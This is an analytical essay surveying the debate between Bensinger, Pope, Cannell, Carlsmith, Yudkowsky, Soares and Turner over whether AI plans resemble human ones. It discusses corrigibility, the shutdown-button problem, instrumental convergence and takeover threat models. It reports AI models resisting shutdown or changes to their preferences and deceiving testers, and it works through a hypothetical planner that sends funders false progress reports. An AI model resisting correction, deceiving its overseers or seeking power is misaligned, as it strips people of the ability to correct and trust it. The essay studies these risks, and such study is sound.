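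In the discussion under Bensinger's post, Pope pointed out that split-brain patients, whose brain halves no longer communicate directly, don't all have alien values, even though their brains have a significantly different architecture. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who have the surgery that separates the halves as adults have already formed their values. They don't show which values would have formed in a brain that was built differently from the start.

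Bensinger says that human plans do not look like random draws, and that AI development builds search processes which in turn build other search processes. Pope also objected that humans came about in the same way, since evolution searched for brains and brains search for plans. He argued that if layered search tends to produce random-looking plans, ours should look random. One commenter answered that humans naturally don't look random to other humans. Another thought Pope had a small point, because if people had turned out to be reliably ambitious and hungry for power, that would be evidence that superintelligent AI would be too, so the fact that they did not must be at least slight evidence against it. It can only be slight evidence because we have a single case, in which the search took place among animals that depended on one another.

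### What networks and brains have in common

Both arguments imply that a language model should resemble a brain on the inside. Cannell claims that language models do end up with the same internal representations as the language areas of the cortex. (A representation is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a word or a face.) The commenter dxu skimmed the papers Cannell relied on and found that most either did not make the claim he needed or did not justify it.

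dxu wanted to know whether a model's concepts match ours. Cannell had mentioned sparse coding, an old explanation of how the visual cortex encodes what we see, as an early success in comparing networks with brains. dxu thought a similarity at that level does not show that two systems have the same concepts, since they could encode information in the same way and still represent different things.

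Another limitation of Pope's evidence is that some of it compares networks only with other networks. He cites work in which researchers joined parts of models from separate training runs, and work in which they trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters while adjusting only 40. Both suggest that networks trained in similar ways turn out alike, but we would get the same results if AI systems all resembled one another and none resembled us.

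Carlsmith cites more direct evidence from interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal activity means. Researchers often find representations that people can recognise. He warns that this evidence has serious selection effects. Someone looking for a representation of honesty may well find one, and will tend to overlook a pattern for which we have no word. He also notes that some concepts are useful to anything that must understand the world. A network may have a concept of trees because there are trees, and an alien studying Earth's plants would have one too.

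Pope considered writing a full comparison of how brains and artificial networks learn. He expected to find evidence both ways, with a small or moderate advantage for his own side, and to conclude that no extreme position was warranted. This seems a fair estimate, but its consequences for plans are limited, because two agents can share a concept and still plan differently, as a burglar and a locksmith do with locks.

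### Does training choose networks at random?

The most technical part of the dispute began with a sentence in the draft post that Bensinger shared on Twitter. Pope took him to mean that training picks a network at random from all those that score well, and told him that this intuition was "wildly wrong".

Training normally uses gradient descent, which starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. It measures the network's error on some examples, makes the small change to the weights that would reduce that error fastest, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Picking a network at random would mean repeatedly redrawing all the weights until a network happened to fit the data. The two methods could produce different networks, because many networks fit the data and gradient descent might favour some of them.

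Pope's evidence was *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (2021), by Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues. They analysed a very simple network in which every learned weight is either +1 or −1. The network has to match the labels that a simpler, hidden network gives to a set of examples. As they increased the number of weights relative to the number of examples, they found two thresholds:

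- At the first threshold, settings of the weights that fit every example begin to exist. Nearly all of these are isolated, with few other good settings nearby, and they do badly on new examples.
- At the second, wide regions appear that are densely packed with good settings. These do well on new examples.

Even after the second threshold, there are still exponentially more isolated settings than settings in the wide regions. A uniform random draw from all the perfect fits would almost certainly produce an isolated one, though finding it would take impractically long. Practical algorithms end up in the wide regions instead. Baldassi and colleagues tested four algorithms, and none could fit the data before the wide regions appeared. If large networks behave the same way, Pope is right that training is nothing like a uniform draw.

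Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked how often SGD arrives at a particular function, which for their purposes is a complete list of the answers a network gives on a set of test examples. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, and let P(S) be the probability that such a network fits the training data S perfectly. If we keep only the networks that fit, the probability of a function f that fits the data is

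P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

Suppose that 1,000 out of a million random networks fit the training data, and 990 of those 1,000 give the same answers on the test. A network drawn at random from the 1,000 then has a 0.99 probability of giving those answers. If SGD also arrives at them about 99 times in 100, its results match those of the random draw.

Mingard and colleagues typically trained between ten thousand and a million networks to estimate how often SGD reached each function. They estimated each function's probability under the random draw with a mathematical approximation that works well for wide networks. The tasks were small, with two possible answers, and used images of handwritten digits and clothing, film reviews, and radar data. The two probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network and several variants of SGD. Some functions that fitted the training data were hundreds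 of orders of magnitude more probable than others, and the probable ones were simple and made few mistakes. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks favour simple functions mainly because far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one. The training method makes a smaller but measurable difference.

A random draw would give a bad predictor for Baldassi's network but a good one for Mingard's. The difference may come from the unusual two-valued weights in Baldassi's network, which one commenter cited as a reason not to read too much into that paper. Neither group studied a large language model.

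Kokotajlo said he lacked the expertise to judge the paper Pope had cited, but that it would not help Pope much even if correct. A random draw that favours wide regions is still random, but from a different distribution. A bias towards simplicity also does not contradict Bensinger, whose random draw favours short plans. Pope therefore wanted someone to specify the distribution. He asked why weighting plans by their length in a formal language should describe SGD at all, and why it should describe SGD better than it describes human learning.

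We can't answer Pope's question with these experiments, because they are about choosing networks and Bensinger's R is a distribution over plans. Even a network picked at random from those that predict human text well would mostly write human-like plans for familiar tasks, so the worry is again about tasks unlike anything in the text. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same function if they agree on the test examples, even if they disagree on every other input, so the close match they found between SGD and random sampling isn't evidence that the two would also match on unfamiliar tasks.

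Another commenter roughly accepted that training favours simple solutions but was not reassured. A baby's brain also trains on predicting what its eyes will see, yet the commenter did not regard excellent visual prediction as one of their main goals in life. So it may be hard to infer the eventual goals of any system, including a human brain, from what it trained on.

### An ideal predictor and the alien orphans

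dxu raised the example of Solomonoff induction. Cannell first replied that such a predictor would effectively recreate human brains, so reading its output would be like reading what people had written in universes close to ours. dxu agreed, and said this made the predictor obviously very different from a human, since we predict our friends without running exact copies of them in our heads.

Cannell then refined his position using AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines this ideal predictor with a reward to pursue. Two AIXI agents with different rewards would have identical models of the world but make different plans, and might well kill each other. Cannell therefore accepts that agents can understand the world in the same way and still have different goals. He is hopeful about language models because they are trained on thoughts people have written down, which contain plans and value judgements.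 A model that distils those thoughts can pick up human values to varying degrees, and developers can influence which values it picks up by controlling the data.

This argument is better than the one from similar learning methods because it explains how values in particular might get into the model. It still depends on the model adopting the values it learns to predict, and a predictor doesn't have to do that, just as a biographer can know exactly what her subject would have thought of a proposal and still vote the other way.

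Cannell also argues that physics allows only a narrow range of efficient solutions, and that real networks, unlike the ideal predictor, should therefore converge on ours. A network does lack the compute to simulate whole universes, but it doesn't face all the same limits as a brain. As one commenter noted, language models can run with far more precision, scale and speed than brains, and a planner with those advantages could use methods that would be hopeless for us.

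The argument about alien children raised on Earth was partly a misunderstanding. When Kokotajlo asked whether intelligent aliens would be more alien than language models, Cannell said yes, obviously, and only later noticed that the aliens in the question would grow up in an orphanage on Earth. He thought such orphans would turn out mostly like us, assuming their brains were about the same size as ours and had evolved in a reasonably similar way. He said something like this had already happened when children from isolated tribes grew up in distant societies. He thinks of minds as software made largely of culture, so the orphans would run human software on alien brains, while a language model runs it on computer chips. He was not sure which would differ more from us.

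The tribal children do not help Cannell's case much, because they have human brains and so show what happens when the culture changes and the biology stays the same. Kokotajlo was asking about the reverse. He also argued that if similar learning algorithms and biases make language models human, they should make the alien orphans even more human. Cannell has to reply that language models learn directly from human output, but the orphans would also do that by watching television.

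### Human concepts before motives

The biographer who votes the other way already had views when she started her research, whereas a language model begins pretraining with none. So Carlsmith thinks it matters that the model learns concepts such as honesty early, when they can still become part of the motives that form later. By contrast, natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because no human had the concept until quite recently.

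Pope draws the same contrast. Evolution could shape only how we learn and what our brains find rewarding, while gradient descent changes the thinking itself. He says we like ice cream because the people who tried it got a reward from their brains and came to want more. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this is hard, especially since the reward often comes from another trained system, and its makers don't know exactly what that system rewards.

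Pope also thinks the easiest goals to give a model are those for which we have the most examples. Yudkowsky's standard hard task is to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the level of cells, without destroying the world. We have no examples of anyone doing this, but we have many of people acting on ordinary human values. Pope would therefore train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions, doing research and avoiding disruption, and have it work towards the strawberry through many steps of research under human supervision.

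A plan for fast whole-brain emulation could work in the same way, as a long series of steps that each look like ordinary science. Bensinger would object that nearly everything in new scientific work lies outside the model's training data. Pope's method is most convincing where supervisors can judge each step, but a difficult enough project will include steps they can't judge.

Carlsmith writes that fairly basic training methods have so far produced decent behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI thinking is extremely alien. He complains that people who worry about alignment often count every strange incident as evidence for their view but don't count good behaviour as evidence at all. He is right that this is inconsistent, but how much we should learn from good behaviour depends on whether the system could have gained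 anything by behaving badly.

Models' bad behaviour is also some evidence that they inherit human ways of planning. Models have deceived people and resisted being shut down in tests, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2025, they had mostly done so for reasons we can recognise, such as finishing a task or trying to be helpful. He had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange goal, though he added that this could change fast.

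### Characters and written plans

Pretraining teaches a model how many different people plan. The same network can continue a grant application or a ransom note. Later training makes one character the default, normally a helpful assistant, but does not necessarily erase the others. Carlsmith mentions that models shifting between personas that people would recognise could explain some of their bad behaviour.

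If models work this way, we should predict a model's plan by asking which character is making it. This would make prediction easier, since we know a fair amount about how con artists and loyal employees behave. But a model that plans like a human could still do harm, because it might plan like a con artist. Asking about the character also becomes less useful as the task gets harder. Nobody has observed a loyal employee who could design a brain emulation alone in a week, so the training text contains only guesses about what such a person would do.

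Pope suggested that models might even inherit something like empathy. Soares had argued that people tend to understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. Pope thinks language models do this too, so an emotion a model attributes to someone else can affect its own decisions about that person. He considers the effect very weak. Plenty of people enjoy imagining their enemies in terrible pain, and he noted that newer models were less easily confused in this way than older ones.

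One commenter thought Pope focused too much on individual networks and too little on the systems people build out of them. Some of those systems strengthen the case for human-like planning. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have written about language agents, programs built around a language model that keep their goals and plans in ordinary language. Such a program might store the sentence "find out which laboratories rent electron microscopes", prompt the model for a way to do it, and store the answer as the next part of the plan. A supervisor can read the plan before the program acts on it, and the plan is written in the kind of language the model learned best from human writing.

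This helps only to the extent that the words determine what the agent does and mean to the model what they mean to us. A plan written in English can still be strange. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about human concepts in AI, but he writes that some reasoning traces gave him a creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind". The traces were published in work on scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

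## The case that AI plans can be unlike ours and still be safe

Those reasoning traces might be a fair sample of how AI systems think. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look very strange if we understood them, and that more powerful systems built in similar ways would be at least as strange. He still doesn't think catastrophe follows. His essay is partly a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he reconstructs their central argument in four steps:

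1. Anything like current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. What such an AI would most want is a world that people would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind would be in a position to get what it most wants, by taking over the world.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create a worthless world.

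Carlsmith has doubts about the strange drives, because models learn human concepts early, but he grants them for the sake of argument. He mainly objects to the inference that an AI able to take over would do so. A bank clerk can badly want the money in the vault and know the combination, yet never steal it. An AI might likewise prefer a world without us but also have motives that stop it from acting on that preference.

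Carlsmith also points out that the argument works just as well without strangeness, as long as the AI's values are not exactly right. This is an older worry, known as the fragility of value. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might fill the universe with copies of a single excellent experience. Two standards of value that agree about ordinary situations can disagree wildly about extreme ones, and a powerful AI that searches for the best possible world will end up among the extremes. He notes that this reasoning would also apply to slight differences between two people's values. If so, human-like values would not make it safe to give an AI control of the world either.

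### Ruling the world and following instructions

Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of AI that people might try to build. A sovereign AI has values so good that people could let it run the future without being able to correct it. A corrigible AI doesn't want exactly what we want, but somehow doesn't take over. Carlsmith agrees that current methods cannot produce a sovereign with good enough values. He doesn't want one anyway, because even an AI with perfect values would probably take over in order to do more good. Yudkowsky and Soares also think corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but they expect the attempt to fail.

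A sovereign cares about outcomes, whereas Carlsmith wants an AI whose most important motives concern its own actions. He compares this to honesty. An honest person refuses to lie even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Someone who wanted as few lies as possible would tell the one lie. Similarly, Carlsmith's AI would obey an instruction to shut down even though it could not obey any instructions afterwards.

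He suspects that motives of this kind can contain more errors before they become dangerous. An AI that seeks the best possible outcome by a slightly wrong standard is likely to find the places where the standard is most wrong. It also has a reason to gain power, since power helps bring about nearly any outcome. An AI that refuses certain actions only has to judge the actions available to it. Even if it tried to choose the most honest action and had a slightly odd idea of honesty, it might choose something peculiar, but there is no general reason why that would involve taking over the world.

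### Two strange planners

Suppose a laboratory asks two AI planners to finish the wiring map of a mouse brain by December. Both have an odd preference for plans with a lot of repetition, because such plans happened to score well in training. One carries out whichever plan it ranks highest. The other first discards every plan that involves deceiving the people it works for, then ranks the rest by the same odd preference.

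The work is behind schedule, and the plan that both planners would rank highest is to send the funders the same false progress report every Monday until they pay for more microscopes. The unfiltered planner does this. The filtered planner instead asks the funders for one more microscope every Monday, in identical words, until they agree or tell it to stop. No scientist would ask this way, but the funders know the truth and can say no.

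The filtered planner's distribution A is far from the human distribution H, and its reasons are as alien as the other planner's, but its plans are safer. How safe they are depends on what the filter covers. A rule against deception, for example, would not stop the planner from openly cutting off another laboratory's electricity. Carlsmith wants AI systems to reject every kind of rogue behaviour. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he is fairly optimistic about writing instructions that require this, because sabotage, escape and attempts to take over the world would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions.

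The filter might also have a slightly wrong idea of deception. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it elsewhere. He compares this to two people, Bob and Sally, who both care about honesty but would disagree about some far-fetched cases. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, a small difference between her idea of honesty and Bob's gives you little reason to expect him to lie. The filtered planner might refuse to help with a surprise party because it counts the surprise as deception, but this mistake would do no serious harm.

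He complains that the arguments for the fragility of value have no worked-out equivalent for corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that a slight change in what an AI refuses to do, with no effect on its behaviour in training, would probably lead it to seek power catastrophically later. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is sure of disaster, but it doesn't show that the change would be harmless, which is what a developer needs to know.

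### Cats and loopholes

Carlsmith's favourite comparison is with image classifiers, programs that learn to label pictures. They make mistakes no person would make. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that we barely notice, and the program will label it as something else. Yet classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures somewhat unlike those in their training. Carlsmith asks us to compare two tasks:

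- Given a set of pictures, identify those that contain cats and choose one.
- Given a set of options, identify those that fit a common-sense reading of some instructions and choose one.

He thinks training carries over fairly well to new pictures in the cat task, and would probably carry over in the instructions task too. He says he is no expert on the evidence, and that an AI that might destroy the world would have to meet a far higher standard. He also assumes that the training examples are accurate and that the AI isn't behaving well just to pass its tests.

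The comparison is weakest where the options come from a search. Nobody selects an ordinary photograph for its ability to fool a classifier, but a planner that looks hard for a plan that works may select one that gets past its own filter. Suppose the filter wrongly accepts one deceptive plan in 10,000, and that its errors are independent. If the planner considers *n* deceptive plans, the chance that at least one gets through is

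1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

The chance that at least one deceptive plan gets through the filter is 0.01% for a single plan, about 63% for 10,000 plans and over 99% for 50,000. If deceptive plans tend to work better than honest ones, the planner will probably choose one that got through. A real filter's errors would cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a filter that is nearly always right about the plans someone shows it could still fail on almost every hard task.

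Carlsmith is aware of the problem. He contrasts recognising an unfamiliar cat with producing the most cat-like image possible, and suspects that recognition can work with a less accurate concept because nothing pushes the concept to its limits. He hopes that refusing rogue options will be more like recognition. But he concedes in a footnote that small errors matter if the AI relies on a rule to restrain a separate drive towards some outcome. He has since said that intense search is a good reason to worry about whether good behaviour will carry over.

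The same footnote suggests a way to reduce the danger. If the AI pursues the wiring map only because its instructions call for it, a situation that confuses its understanding of instructions might also weaken its pursuit of the map. The AI would then become less useful, which is a much easier problem to deal with than an AI going rogue. But a developer who rewards an AI for finished maps may give it a drive to finish maps, and that drive could survive the confusion.

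### Ways round a refusal

Researchers call one version of this problem the nearest unblocked neighbour. If the filtered planner can't send a false report, it might send an accurate one that leaves out the failed scans. If its developers forbid omissions, it might put the failures in an appendix because the funders never read it. Carlsmith describes the worry that any list of forbidden actions will have gaps through which an AI can still seek power. He agrees that the problem is real, but thinks developers may be able to identify and rule out many of the most important kinds of rogue behaviour in advance. He adds that the worry, if sound, applies even to an AI with the best human ethics, because it might have so many ways to take over that it could find one that broke none of its principles.

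It is also hard to decide how strongly an AI should refuse to do something, such as lie. If the refusal is too weak, the AI will lie when enough is at stake. If it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it does could count as a lie, and no longer be very useful. Carlsmith would give such refusals a large but finite weight. He also mentions that an AI unwilling to lie might build another AI that is willing.

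Whether these gaps lead to disaster depends partly on how much the AI has to gain. Carlsmith weighs how satisfied the AI is with the best it can get without going rogue, how averse it is to the rogue actions themselves, how much it fears the results of failing, and how much it wants the power that success would bring. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that is never fully satisfied, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but not necessarily enough, because a slight preference is enough only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI.

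So Carlsmith also relies on limiting what an AI can do. He thinks this is most realistic for systems of intermediate ability, which he wants to use to help make later systems safe. If a takeover attempt could easily fail, the AI's refusals don't have to be as strong. With a superintelligence that could take over in hundreds of ways, safety would depend much more on its refusals.

Developers could also try to build less ambitious AI systems. Carlsmith sees little commercial demand for an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe, and thinks that some useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, need only short-term aims. A commenter on his essay objected that companies are trying to build agents that act for people over longer and longer periods. Carlsmith accepts that some AIs will have to pursue results over years, and that developers therefore can't avoid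 the problem altogether.

### Whether capable minds resist correction

Yudkowsky and Soares had already explained, in online material for their book, why they expect corrigibility to fail. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, reproduces several passages from that material. They compare changing an AI's goals to offering someone a pill that would make them enjoy murder. You would refuse the pill because you object to the murders now, even though you would be happy with the results after taking it. They argue that an AI has a similar reason to resist any change to its goals, whatever those goals are. They also argue that solving hard problems requires finding ways around obstacles, and that an AI can use the same thinking to get around its programmers' restrictions.

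MIRI took a simple problem to mathematicians. Let U₁ measure how well an AI follows its user's instructions, and U₂ how cleanly it shuts down. Pressing a button should switch the AI from maximising U₁ to maximising U₂. But an AI maximising U₁ will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button, because a shutdown would lower its U₁ score.

An obvious fix is to have the AI maximise a combined score V, which equals U₁ if nobody presses the button and U₂ if somebody does. The AI then prefers whichever outcome it expects to score higher. Suppose the designers adjust the two scores so that it expects 10 points either way. If a setback means it expects only 6 points when nobody presses the button, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. If the work goes better than expected, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. MIRI's workshops found no good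 solution, though Yudkowsky and Soares say the world has put little effort into the problem.

Carlsmith thinks this research suffered from focusing on agents that always maximise a single consistent score. An AI that simply won't interfere with the button doesn't compare scores before deciding. Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will come to act as if they were maximising a consistent score, because others can exploit agents that don't, for example by getting them to pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Carlsmith answers that an AI can have consistent preferences at each moment even if they change over time. He also doubts that the losses from such exploitation would be large enough to matter, since charisma seems to help people succeed much more than immunity to clever bets does.

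Carlsmith seems right that the button problem doesn't rule out an AI that refuses certain actions. But another commenter on his essay pointed out that his AI is still in conflict with itself, because one part plans how to get a hard task done and another part forbids some of the plans. The original hope for corrigibility was to have no such conflict. The commenter thought that people manage to follow rules partly because they care about their self-image and enjoy thinking of themselves as good, whereas current training would more likely give an AI a layer of rules around a planner aimed at results. This raises Bensinger's question about the human machinery again, since refusing to do wrong might itself depend on parts of our psychology that an AI lacks.

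Max Harms, another researcher, would remove the conflict by making deference to human control the AI's only objective, leaving no other goals or moral values for that deference to restrain. Wilbin, who interviewed him, reports that developers would reward a model for being willing to shut itself down or give up power. But Carlsmith's own reasoning suggests that a slight misunderstanding of what human control means becomes more serious if the AI pursues that objective as hard as it can. The commenter, who favours this approach, hopes that an AI which roughly wants people to be in charge would also want to correct such misunderstandings.

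### From tests to real opportunities

Developers can test an AI's refusals only where a failure would do little damage, but then have to rely on them where a failure could do a great deal. When Soares was asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking, before his book came out, why helpful chatbots shouldn't give us hope, he said that an AI that mostly does what you want in training may do nothing of the kind once it is smarter. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page that accompanies the book, argues that practically every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, because it would have options that nobody has had before. It compares these choices to our food, since nearly everything we eat is extreme by the standards of our distant ancestors.

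Carlsmith thinks developers could make the change more gradual. They could increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at its new level before trusting it with more. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work. If the AI can't tell which pieces they will check, its dangerous opportunities look just like the cases it is still learning from. He has since compared the AI to a brain emulation. You would want to know the emulated person well before giving them a high-stakes job, and you wouldn't also give them an untested intelligence drug on their first day.

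This is sensible advice, but developers can follow it only if they know when an AI has dangerous options and have time for the tests. Carlsmith has conceded that the situation would be much worse if a company switched to an unfamiliar kind of AI in the middle of a race. Tests also reveal less if the AI is behaving well on purpose. A commenter on his essay observed that an AI that only wanted reward would work well as long as it couldn't escape. Carlsmith is very worried about this kind of deception, and thinks strange motives could lead to it.

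Each side has some reason to distrust how the other uses evidence from today's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which the model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and say that well-informed people had been predicting such results since the 2000s. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that when evidence points the other way, people who argue like this say their principles apply only to superintelligence. Carlsmith guessed in 2025 that advanced AIs would do an enormous amount of useful safety research if they followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of the time. That may be true, but those chatbots rarely had much to gain by misbehaving.

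Carlsmith is only somewhat more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. He shares their alarm at the idea of having to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if those AIs have strange drives, which he thinks would be extremely dangerous. He wants earlier systems to help researchers either make AI motives more human-like or find a way to build AI that people can control more precisely. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he also says it is important for AI to think as we do in philosophy.

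He has since added that human-like motives would bring their own problems. Developers confine AI systems, test them repeatedly and alter their values, which would be a deeply abnormal situation for a person. An AI that had learned to react as people do might respond badly to it.

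## Are most plans that achieve a hard goal dangerous, whoever makes them?

Carlsmith puts much of his hope in what an AI will refuse to do. Refusals would help less if the danger came from the task itself, because an AI that rejected every dangerous plan might have no plan left that worked. Bensinger thinks the danger does come from the task, but in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* he also contrasts random plans with those of brilliant humans, so he must think the planner makes some difference. We can use probability theory to separate the planner's contribution to the danger from the task's.

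### Prior odds and success ratios

Suppose a plan generator proposes plans for some goal, and we keep only the ones that succeed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that one of these is dangerous are

odds(dangerous given success) = prior odds of a dangerous plan × P(success given dangerous) / P(success given safe).

The prior odds compare how often the generator proposes dangerous plans with how often it proposes safe ones, regardless of whether the plans would work. The fraction, or success ratio, compares how often dangerous plans achieve the goal with how often safe ones do. A plan to seize the world's laboratories counts as dangerous here even if the police would stop it on the first day, because the success ratio already accounts for plans that fail. The numbers below are illustrative.

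| Planner | Prior odds | Success ratio | Odds given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless: proposes dangerous plans as often as safe ones | 1:1 | 10 | 10:1 |
| Scrupulous: rarely proposes dangerous plans | 1:10,000 | 10 | 1:1,000 |
| Scrupulous, and too weak to seize anything | 1:10,000 | 0.01 | 1:1,000,000 |
| Scrupulous, but with a task at which safe plans almost never work | 1:10,000 | 10,000 | 1:1 |

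The reckless planner and the scrupulous one with the same success ratio differ only in their priors, but their results differ by a factor of 10,000. Values and thinking style affect the results through the prior. A scientist may never propose stealing a microscope, either because she thinks theft is wrong or because the idea doesn't occur to her, and the effect on the prior is the same.

A planner's capability mainly affects the ratio of how often dangerous plans work to how often safe ones do. If our scientist tried to steal a microscope, the police would probably catch her, so her dangerous plans work less often than her safe ones. For a planner that could break into every laboratory's computers, dangerous plans might work more often. The ratio also depends on the task, since some goals are much easier than others to reach by honest means. Anyone who says the danger is in the task, regardless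 of the planner, is therefore claiming that the ratio is so large that no realistic prior could make up for it.

The formula measures how useful a dangerous step is by how much it raises the chance of success. But Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and raising the probability of achieving it is only one candidate.

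The planner in the bottom row of the table hardly ever proposes anything dangerous, but when one of its plans succeeds, that plan is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Suppose its dangerous plans work half the time and its safe ones work once in 20,000 attempts. Out of about 10,000 proposals, we would expect one dangerous plan and one success, and the success is as likely to come from the dangerous plan as from all the safe ones combined. Even with such a large difference in success rates, anyone who asked this planner for a single plan and tried it would almost certainly get a harmless failure. The danger arises when someone keeps asking and discards the failures, for instance by testing each plan in a simulation until one works.

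### Two kinds of convergence

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, objects to the idea that danger can lie in the set of possible plans, whoever the planner is. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, including its goals and rules of thumb. When a commenter worried that the word would make people think of human minds, Turner invited alternatives but decided it was "pretty good here, despite some flaws".

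Turner's essay distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what most goals give an AI reason to do. Success-conditioned convergence is the claim that most plans that would achieve a hard goal involve the AI behaving dangerously. A person could accept either claim and reject the other. For example, you might think that an AI with almost any goal would want money, but that there are plenty of harmless ways to cure cancer. Bensinger calls his claim about plans "instrumental convergence". Turner thinks this has confused people, and admits that the difference was subtle to him too.

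Both claims need a rule by which the AI selects plans. To get from "most goals give reason to seek power" to "most AIs will seek power", we have to assume something about how an AI turns its goals into actions, because if an AI ignored its goals, they wouldn't lead it to seek power. And "most successful plans" has no definite meaning until we decide how much weight to give each plan. Bensinger gives more weight to shorter plans, which already assumes something about how the planner chooses. Turner points out that giving every plan equal weight would be an assumption too. An AI that dislikes lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people, even if both have the same plans available.

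Turner does think reality limits the planner. He imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. He can't eat both, however he thinks about the problem. The building determines which snacks he can get, but we would have to know something about Turner to predict which door he will take.

### What a safe plan costs

To make this precise, Turner describes a planner that looks only at success:

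f(Plans) = the plan in Plans with the highest probability of success.

Turner compares this planner with one that must also satisfy a safety constraint, which he assumes is correct. The second planner won't choose a dangerous plan, but it may have to accept a lower chance of success. He calls the difference the alignment tax. If the best plan of any kind for building a brain emulation had a 75% chance of working, and the best safe plan had a 60% chance, the tax would be 15 percentage points. The size of the tax is a fact about the world, but whether an AI accepts the lower chance of success for the sake of safety depends on the AI.

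If the tax is zero, a safe plan works as well as any other, so if an AI chooses a dangerous one, the cause is how it chooses plans. At the other extreme, some goals have no safe plan. Turner's example is torturing everyone forever, where the danger is in the task and the only remedy is not to try. He doesn't think Bensinger puts brain emulation in this category. For goals in between, the outcome depends on both the task and the planner. An honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a promising but dangerous plan and keep looking. Turner expects less restraint from MechaHitler, the name xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself in 2025.

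The alignment tax compares the best safe plan with the best plan overall, while the success ratio compares averages. If most safe plans for a brain emulation were hopeless but one was excellent, the success ratio would be large and the tax close to zero. The AI's ability to search for safe plans would then matter a great deal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a well-known example of what a planner might do if it cared only about success. Somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone several tumours to test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that such a system need not have such a primitive understanding of what people want. He put the case to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. It refused to infect anyone and said that its goal would be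 to save lives and prevent suffering. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that a system can understand an instruction as its author meant it, but it is much weaker evidence about which plan a system would choose if it could carry the plan out, because GPT-4o had nothing to gain by recommending the tumours.

Turner does not rule out a weaker conjecture, that training an AI hard for success might, by default, produce a planner that chooses dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. This would support most of Bensinger's practical conclusion, but it is a claim about training and needs evidence about training. Turner adds that it doesn't help to argue that companies will prefer AIs that seek only success because they are more profitable. That argument is about how companies trade safety against success, and we would still have to ask how the AI makes the same trade. He also says he isn't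 arguing that very powerful AI would be safe.

One commenter on Turner's essay thought it had not dealt with the best version of the argument, and gave an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an opening with a sliding door. If you slide the door shut, you will not trap nearly all the gas on one side, and a good explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the particles have nearly all of them on one side. That explanation is good even though you could in principle have installed a device that tracked each particle and moved the door very fast to let particles through in only one direction, because you did not install one. In the same way, "most programs that lead to mind uploading kill humanity" could be a good first explanation of why a real AI would kill us, even though other AIs are possible in principle. The commenter had no firm view on whether it is. Turner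 answered that it would still be wrong to blame the programs instead of the way we arrive at a distribution over them.

The commenter is right that Turner's point about what is possible in principle doesn't show how hard it would be to build a planner that avoids the dangerous plans. But counting arrangements works for the gas because an ordinary door doesn't sort the particles, whereas training on human writing does sort plans, at least for familiar tasks.

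### Short plans and adequate plans

Even Bensinger's random draw may be less deadly than he thinks. A commenter on his post pointed out that a plan for taking over the world might be longer than one that leaves the world alone, since it has to describe the takeover as well as the neuroscience. If each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance of being drawn, a plan that needs 20 more digits to describe a takeover is about a million times less likely to come up. Bensinger might reply that a takeover makes success so secure that a great many variations on the plan would also work, and that together they make up for the extra length. The commenter objects that we can't assume there are enough variations to do that.

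On the other hand, making a plan safe also adds length. In the earlier example, the program pushed the piano out of the window because using the stairs took more steps. "Get money" is shorter than "get money in ways that people would accept", and a full account of what people would accept could be very long. Bensinger may be right about the random draw, but nobody has calculated which of these effects is largest, so his "very high probability" is a judgement.

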